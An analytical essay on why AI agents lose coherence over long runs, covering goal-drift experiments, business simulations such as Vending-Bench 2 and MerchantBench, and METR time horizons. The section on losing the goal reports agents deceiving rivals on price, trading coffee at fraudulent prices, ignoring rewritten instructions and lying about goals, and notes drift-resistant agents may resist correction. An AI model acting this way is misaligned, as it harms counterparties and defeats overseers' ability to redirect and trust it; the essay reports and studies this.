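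Arike and colleagues tested whether the length of the temporary phase caused this by replacing the phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply for almost every model. When they instead filled the phase with examples of the agent answering its messages with random strings, drift rose with the number of examples. This suggests that agents continue a pattern of past behaviour, much as the models in the running-total task did. But most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive. A repeated token is easier to ignore than months of real business, so the first test may understate the effect of length.

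### Drift inherited from another agent

The newer models in Menon and colleagues' study date from 2025 and include GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure alone. The researchers then had each model take over a fund in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let it see the old history.

Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted even further after taking over. Models that reason before acting resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the hardest version of the test, which included a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten steps.

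Most of the others recognised the right goal in that version and invested new money correctly, but didn't sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, because the instructions explicitly required the agent to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. Keeping the stocks could equally be a failure to carry out a goal the agent still had.

The unsold stocks may also explain why reasoning helped less here than in the running-total task. A model can ignore a wrong total in its history and work out the right one, but an agent that ignores its history still holds the bad stocks it inherited and has to repair the portfolio.

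Inherited drift could matter whenever a company lets a cheap model do routine work and then hands the job to a stronger one. How much it matters is uncertain, because the stock-trading experiments used ten runs per condition and results varied a lot between runs of the same model. Menon and colleagues also tested a simulated emergency room and found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting.

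The researchers also tested whether drift comes from a general weakness in putting the developer's instructions above a user's. When the two openly conflicted, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the developer in every run, as expected. But Qwen3-235B followed the developer next most often, even though it drifted easily. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, yet it drifted less in some of the other tests. A model that passes a short obedience test may therefore still drift over a long run.

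### Random variation

Long runs might also fail because a model's behaviour varies at random, and more steps or longer reasoning give it more opportunities to vary. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures this by splitting a model's error into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

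Suppose the best price for a can of cola is $2.00. An agent that charges $2.50 in every run has a bias of 0.50 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 0.25. An agent that charges $1.50 in half its runs and $2.50 in the other half is right on average, but its variance is 0.25. The two agents have the same error, but error-incoherence is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

*The Hot Mess of AI* uses the split between bias and variance to distinguish two kinds of risk. Failures dominated by bias would look like consistently pursuing a wrong objective, while those dominated by variance would look like industrial accidents. The paper's title comes from a 2023 theory by Sohl-Dickstein, which suggests that behaviour becomes less coherent as intelligence increases.

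Splitting errors into bias and variance describes their pattern better than it identifies their cause. The early vending agents misread delivery dates so consistently that the mistake would count as bias, but they weren't pursuing a wrong objective. An agent with a harmful goal might pursue it differently in every run, which would look like variance if researchers measured its actions rather than its results. The formula is also much easier to apply to a single choice, such as a price, than to a whole run, because nobody knows the best sequence of decisions for a simulated year.

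Randomness explains little of the models' failure in the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues had a model answer each turn several times and took the most common answer. This should remove most mistakes if the model is usually right and its mistakes are independent, but accuracy improved only marginally. The models also showed the same trends when the researchers turned off random sampling, in which a model picks among likely next words by chance.

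Longer reasoning also didn't make the models less reliable at this task. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers in one turn, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 4.8 earned less when it reasoned more, but the extra text also filled its context window sooner, so the lower earnings aren't clear evidence of randomness either.

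### What helps

Researchers have tried several ways to keep agents coherent, but few have tested one remedy while holding everything else constant.

The models that took good notes did best in the startup simulation, but writing notes more often was not enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in its notes more often than GLM-5 (4.6 times per 100 turns versus 2.7) but ended with less than a tenth as much money. Sonnet often didn't follow its own notes.

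In MerchantBench, agents earned more on average with the Hermes framework than with a simpler one, but Hermes's extra memory tools didn't keep them active. In their quietest 30 days, the eight models acted in an average of 39% of their turns with Hermes and 43% with the simpler framework. The gain in earnings must have come from better decisions or more efficient turns, and the comparison can't show how much of it was due to memory.

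**Reminders and clearer instructions.** Repeating the goal in strong terms nearly eliminated drift in the simulated fund when the agent faced only outside pressure, but it helped less when the agent had to switch goals. Menon and colleagues found that explicitly telling the agent it must reinvest existing holdings let GPT-5-mini recover consistently after a takeover, but most other models improved only slightly or not at all.

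A reminder has to address what went wrong. In the simulation by Backlund and Petersson, derailed agents received the standard reminder hundreds of times, usually without effect. The reminder didn't include the fact that the missing goods had since arrived.

In the running-total task, models lasted longer when the harness showed them only the most recent turns, which removed old mistakes from view. This works because the model needs only its last total, whereas a model running a startup also needs older information. When He and colleagues lengthened the history from 20 turns to 30, GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds rose by 123% and Gemini 3 Flash's by 27%, but both did worse when it was longer still.

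Hermes summarises old history instead of cutting it, but it differs from the simpler framework in too many other ways to show whether summaries are better.

Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck their previous total before every turn. Gemma 3 models improved at first, then failed sooner because the checks used up their context window. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

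Outside supervision has also had mixed results. The chief executive agent in Anthropic's office shop probably didn't help, but the controller in *Push Your Agent* clearly did in some settings. One likely reason is that the controller had reliable information from an external checker, while the chief executive ran on the same model as the agent it supervised.

**Training.** John Schulman predicted in 2024 that training on longer projects would make models much more coherent. Reasoning models are resistant to their own past errors, which fits his view that training can help, but developers trained those models on reasoning, not necessarily on long tasks. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one on short tasks and one on long ones, and then have both run the same simulated business.

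### Why a note can preserve a mistake

When the harness cuts old text, it removes the model's past mistakes in that text, but any mistake in the notes stays, and the evidence that would have exposed it may be gone. The model then reads a confident statement without seeing the uncertain observation it was based on.

In MerchantBench, Claude Opus 4.8 used its memory tool 261 times in three runs with Hermes and labelled its working theories with the day and whether it considered them validated or rejected. Even so, it nearly emptied its shop in one run because of a false theory about weak products. Products that are no longer on sale bring in no orders, so by removing them the agent stopped getting the sales data that could have shown its theory was wrong.

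Qwen3.7-Max's false end date did much less harm, because it was only three days away when the agent began to act on it. After that day passed, the shop was still open, and the agent could not explain this away in its notes.

Accurate notes can also go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped updating its notes early in one startup run, and they still listed $152,000 in funds when the company was $3,000 in debt. The harness could prevent this mistake by showing the current balance beside the notes. When an agent writes down a theory, it could also record the observations behind it and set a date to test it again.

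### Losing the goal and pursuing it by bad means

An agent can behave badly without losing track of anything. When GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and then undercut it by a cent, it was pursuing its assigned goal effectively. Better memory and less drift would make such an agent even more effective. Menon and colleagues point out that deceptive agents' inability to stick to a goal over long contexts currently limits the risk they pose, and that agents that resist drift may also resist correction.

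In one experiment by Menon and colleagues, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its instructions to make cutting emissions its goal. They left its earlier work in the history. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers suggest that the models either didn't notice the change or chose to ignore it. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. If the instructions had stayed the same, continuing to pursue profit would have counted as perfect resistance to drift.

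Asking an agent what its goal is can help show whether it has lost sight of the original one. At the end of runs that combined a temporary goal with outside pressure, Arike and colleagues asked each agent what goal it was following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hardly drifted, never named a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while GPT-4o mini named one in a large majority of runs. But the answer won't always reveal a problem, because an agent that cheats to make money can truthfully say that its goal is to make money, and a deceptive agent can lie.

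Changing the rules is more informative in such cases. In CoffeeBench, agents stopped trading coffee at absurd prices when the researchers added one sentence prohibiting fraud. They had understood their goal and chosen a method their instructions didn't prohibit. The same sentence would probably not have stopped the vending agent that wrote to the FBI, because it believed it was reporting a fraud.

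## Simulation scores compared with time horizons

Vending-Bench 2 measures long-run performance as a bank balance in dollars, and METR's time horizon measures it in hours of human work. Both figures have risen quickly since 2025. There is no simple way to convert one into the other, because a time horizon summarises success on many separate tasks, while a bank balance is the result of one continuous run.

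### From human times to a curve

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

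An agent then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, this is a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where

- t is the time the task takes a skilled human;
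- p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success;
- h is its 50% time horizon, since p is 50% when t equals h;
- β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.58. With that value, the curve predicts success on 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. The model's success rate therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon.

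The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor, so an employee who knows the code might need much less time.

### Current values and doubling times

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
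|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5–66 h |

The first five rows come from a January 2026 update in which METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in the curve fitting had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

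The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

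The estimated growth rate of the time horizon depends on the starting year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR again found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

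METR's newest results, from 20 November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates publicly available models. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse at work that needs judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

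The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to account for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling times by more than 10%. For example, if the people METR timed were all twice as slow as they should have been, every horizon would be twice as long, but the growth rate would stay the same. The trend could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but this possibility is untested.

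### A simulated year in human hours

The one person who took the original Vending-Bench covered 67 simulated days in five hours, or about four and a half minutes a day. At that pace, a full year would take

365 / 67 × 5 ≈ 27 hours.

This estimate is rough because it is based on one person's time on the older, easier version, which had no dishonest suppliers or refund demands. Someone who took twice as long over each day of Vending-Bench 2 would need about 54 hours. Even at that pace, a simulated year would take closer to a working week than to a year of work.

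Finishing the simulated year still doesn't establish that a model has a 27-hour time horizon, because METR's tasks have a success criterion and the vending simulation only has a balance. At the human's rate of profit, the balance after a year would be roughly $2,400. GPT-6 Astra, with about $15,500, succeeds if the threshold is the human's balance, but every model fails if it is the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates for a strong human strategy. Astra's horizon for this job could therefore be above or below 27 hours, depending on the threshold.

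It is also debatable whether the year is one long task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has been tried.

Running the shop for a year lies between the two. The months have to be run in order because the stock, cash and supplier relationships carry over. But a new manager with a good page of notes could probably take over on most mornings without much loss. One could test this by having a different person run the shop each week with only the previous manager's notes. If together they earned nearly as much as one person running it all year, the simulation would mostly be a short task repeated many times, and the long-horizon part would be keeping the notes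 accurate.

### If every error were fatal

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model of why agents fail more often on longer tasks. It assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent is equally likely to make a fatal error in every minute of human working time. Its chance of success is then

p(t) = 0.5^(t / h).

An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks, with its success rate halving for each additional hour.

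One can apply the same idea to a vending year of 5,000 messages. For an agent to survive it half the time, its chance q of a fatal error in each message must satisfy

(1 − q)^5000 = 0.5,

which gives q ≈ 0.014%, or about one fatal error in 7,200 messages. To survive 90% of the time, it would need a rate of about 0.002%.

No model is that accurate in every message. But an agent doesn't need to be if it can repair its mistakes. Suppose 1% of messages contain an error that would eventually ruin the business. Without repairs, the agent would have an even chance of reaching message 69 and practically no chance of reaching message 5,000. To survive the year half the time, it has to repair about 98.6% of those errors:

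1 − 0.014% / 1% ≈ 98.6%.

Surviving 90% of the time would require repairing about 99.8% of errors. The 1% error rate is an assumption, and counting errors more strictly would raise the required share of repairs. But by this arithmetic, a model that repairs nearly all of its errors will outlast one that makes half as many but rarely detects them.

METR's data only partly fit Ord's constant-hazard model, under which the 80% horizon should be about 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but the reported figure was 27 minutes. This is one noisy measurement, and METR's analysis of GPT-5 is more useful evidence. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the older tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

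These consistent results show that GPT-5's success depended heavily on which task it got, and that some tasks were beyond it. If every task of a given length carried the same risk, such results would be rare. An agent with a 50% chance on each attempt would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64. Differences between tasks would also help explain the low 80% horizon of Opus 4.5, because a model that can't do certain short tasks at all will struggle to reach 80% success on short tasks. A constant hazard may still describe what happens within a single task, but each task would need its own rate.

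### What recovery changes

Almost no single message can end a year-long run of Vending-Bench 2. An agent that did nothing would last about 260 days, because its $500 covers 250 daily fees and the run ends only after it misses more than ten in a row. Even in the 2025 test, one run of Gemini 2.0 Flash did nothing useful for more than 700 messages and then started selling again. An agent usually loses time and money after an error, and how much it loses depends on how long it takes to recover.

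A different model describes this better. Suppose an agent that is on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each message, and an agent that has gone wrong has a 20% chance of noticing and recovering. In the long run, it spends

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 4.8%

of its messages off track. The figures are invented, but the consequence is general. With a constant hazard, a run twice as long cuts the chance of finishing from 50% to 25%. With recovery, the agent is off track for the same share of a longer run, so it earns about twice as much in twice the time.

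Real runs fit neither model exactly. A false note can make later errors more likely, as it did when a small model playing Pokémon recorded that it couldn't move in any direction. In the vending simulation, savings can make later mistakes less damaging, since an agent with $8,000 in the bank can survive a fraud that would have bankrupted it in the first week. A full year without bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that the agent made few serious mistakes. Researchers could learn more by using the logs to count the messages between a mistake and its correction.

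METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons partly to models adapting better to their mistakes. A programming agent can run its code, see an error message and try again. In a simulated shop, a mistake may not show until a shelf is empty three weeks later, so an agent that recovers well from coding errors may recover less well from business mistakes.

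### A straight line and an exponential

According to Andon Labs, a straight line rising by $822 a month accounts for 95% of the variation in record scores on Vending-Bench 2. METR fits an exponential curve to time horizons, and found that it fit much better than a straight line for models released up to March 2025. At first sight, business ability seems to be growing more slowly than the ability to do long tasks.

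But the same improvement can look much larger in a time horizon than in a simulation score. Suppose the agent that goes wrong in 1% of its messages halves that rate. If every error were fatal, its time horizon, meaning the number of messages it could survive half the time, would double from 69 to 138. If it can recover as before, the share of time it spends off track falls from 4.8% to 2.4%. It would then earn about 2.4% more if its profit depended only on the time it spends on track.

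One vending machine's earnings are also limited. If the limit is roughly $63,000, the record can grow exponentially for only a short time. The record tripled between November 2025 and November 2026. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach $63,000 in early 2028, compared with the summer of 2031 on the $822 line. A year of records is too short to choose between these forecasts with much confidence, and progress will probably slow as agents use up the easy improvements.

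Andon Labs also extrapolates its trend lines. Chinese models are about 111 days behind Western models, but their record score is rising by $1,047 a month, which is $225 a month faster than the Western record. If both trends stay linear, Chinese models will take the lead in October 2027. The forecast depends on that difference in growth, and a single strong release could change it.

Equal steps in dollars needn't be equally hard either. An agent may earn its first few thousand dollars by keeping the machine full, and the next few thousand only by finding a much cheaper supplier. The same is true of hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much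 easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in time horizons may come from models passing through the two-to-30-minute range.

Fithian's curve converts human time into difficulty for AI. A similar curve for vending balances would need results from many models on both tests, and it would apply only to this simulated market. For example, if Andon Labs doubled the number of customers, balances would rise even if no model had improved.

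### Do the two measures rank models alike?

Too few models have both a simulation score and a METR time horizon to tell whether the two are related. Of the ten leading models that Andon Labs listed in September 2026, only Claude Opus 4.6 appears in METR's update log up to May 2026. METR lists two others from that top ten, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, among the models without a time horizon. A rank correlation can't be calculated from one model, and with two it would always be 1 or -1.

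Opus 4.6 set a record on both measures in February 2026, with a time horizon twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader. This is consistent with the measures having something in common, but newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything, so even a high correlation across many models could mostly reflect their release dates. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a better test.

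Models of similar age can differ widely in the vending simulation. Andon Labs reports that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged $5,422, less than half of Claude Opus 5's $11,182. That gap is too large to attribute to the small number of runs per model. Without time horizons for both models, it is unclear whether Fable 5.1 is worse at long tasks in general or only at running this kind of shop.

Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, did poorly in the vending simulation but came first in CEO-Bench, another simulated business. Since a model's results can differ this much between two simulated businesses, a mismatch between the vending test and METR's software tasks wouldn't show that either is a bad measure of coherence.

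### Persistence or calibration

People who favour simulations can point to what METR's tasks leave out. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a mistake. The vending simulation has all three features, since it has suppliers who bargain (and, in the arena, rivals), limited cash, and bad orders that can't be undone for free.

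Separate tasks also end before certain failures can appear. An agent that writes a false note in the last hour of a METR task won't have to rely on it later, but in a simulated business it might act on that note for months. Lee similarly points out that office tasks often connect to other tasks and that goals can change along the way. Self-contained tasks, however long, can't test whether an agent can handle these connections and changes.

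Time horizons are much easier to interpret than simulation scores. METR timed many people with relevant experience, whereas the vending test has one person's unfinished run and an estimate of what a good strategy could earn. METR's tasks also have a clear criterion for success, so a model can't raise its horizon by finding a supplier that is easier to fool. One odd result also matters less among over 200 tasks than among five or six runs of the same shop.

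The human comparison has weaknesses. METR averages only people's successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure such as 5 hours 20 minutes, but having almost no human data is a bigger problem.

Neither measure shows how well an agent would do at a real job. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Vending-Bench 2 has the same limit, since a bank balance is also an automatic score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest, and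 that the gap is growing. His criticism applies more to the forecasts than to METR's measurements, which METR itself limits mainly to software tasks. The losses of the real shops showed a similar gap between simulated and real businesses.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by estimating a time horizon for shopkeeping. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method outside software, in areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. To test shopkeeping, several people and several models would each run the same shop for a day, a week, a month and a year, with a profit target for each length based on what the people earned. Fitting METR's curve to the results would then give the length at which a model meets the target half the time.

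Such a test would also separate coherence from commercial skill better than a final balance does. A model that haggles badly would miss the target even in the one-week version, while one that meets it for a week and a month but not for a year is probably losing track of something, since the daily work is the same.
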